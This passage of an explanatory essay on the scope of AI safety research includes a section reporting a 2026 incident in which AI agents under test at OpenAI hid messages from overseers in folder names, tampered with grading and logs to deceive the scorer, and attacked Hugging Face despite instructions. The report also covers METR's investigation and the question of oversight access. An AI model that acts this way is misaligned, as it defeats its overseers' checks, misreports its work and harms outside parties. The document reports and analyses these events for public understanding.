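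In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) made a related case based on a review of mostly peer-reviewed papers. They found a great deal of practical work on existing systems, such as making models harder to fool and finding out how they work inside. They argue that tying "AI safety" to human extinction shuts out researchers who care about safety for other reasons, gives the public a false idea of the field, and creates opposition to sensible safety measures among people who don't believe the predictions of extinction.

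The main objection to widening the field is that it would lose its purpose. Money and talent are limited, and Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety. Also, if stopping a chatbot from swearing counts as safety research, a company can spend heavily on safety without reducing the chance that it will lose control of a powerful system. Some researchers who fear extinction were so annoyed by this that they began to call their own subject "AI notkilleveryoneism". Funders also act on the objection. According to Manifund, a Coefficient Giving programme for people founding new safety organisations, launched in September 2026, automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks.

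Avoiding dilution is a good reason for one donor to keep its programme narrow, but a weaker reason for a government institute to ignore bias, because the people it serves may be more likely to lose a job because of a faulty algorithm than to die in a catastrophe. The history of the older fields also offers some support for a broader programme. Genetic counselling, for example, changed its aims only after people from outside human genetics took it up.

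### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which made it much harder for critics to complain that AI safety researchers worried about machines that did not exist. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the incident.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to capture a secret string. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software through the same store, where some noticed traces of the others. On 8 July one agent began to leave messages in the store, disguised as folder names.

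About 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had a way to work out any agent's flag without breaking into anything. They did not rely on it because they inferred from the test's published paper that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI had apparently never built that check, so the simple cheat would have worked. Hundreds of agents instead divided up the work of deceiving the scorer, and tried swapping the target programs for easier ones, altering their own logs and tampering with the grading. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

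The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, and many noted in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their task. At least one refused to take part. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking, and the investigators thought they would probably have stopped many of the attackers' actions.

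AI safety researchers had long predicted that a system pursuing a goal might evade its limits and mislead the people checking it, without anyone asking it to. Berger told Smith that his organisation's early bets had "aged really well", and he is right about this prediction. Readers can accept the evidence without trusting effective altruists, because OpenAI reported the break-in itself. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR's president gave evidence to the Senate in September.

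The break-in doesn't settle the argument about extinction. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they were caught. An argument that AI could permanently escape human control still has to show that much more capable systems would behave similarly and succeed. The investigators also don't know why the agents behaved this way. METR wants companies to find out what "motives" lay behind such incidents and how training produced them. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained its agents to cooperate with each other in some situations, which might explain much of their behaviour, but testing that idea was outside the investigation's scope.

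The evidence of seven hundred misbehaving agents is also compatible with very different views about what to do. Coefficient Giving can cite it to raise more money for safety research, and Gebru and Torres can cite it as a reason to stop trying to build general-purpose systems. Choosing between these responses depends on how much people value the benefits of powerful AI and who they think should decide, which the evidence can't settle.

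METR disclosed its own interests and the limits of its investigation. It took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI decided which dates to cover and left out a later episode in which agents got into OpenAI's own systems. There was so much evidence that the team had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of it. METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings.

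A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI, not the investigators, for these terms. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require companies to grant it after a serious enough incident. Investigators with that power would not have to worry about whether a company would invite them back.
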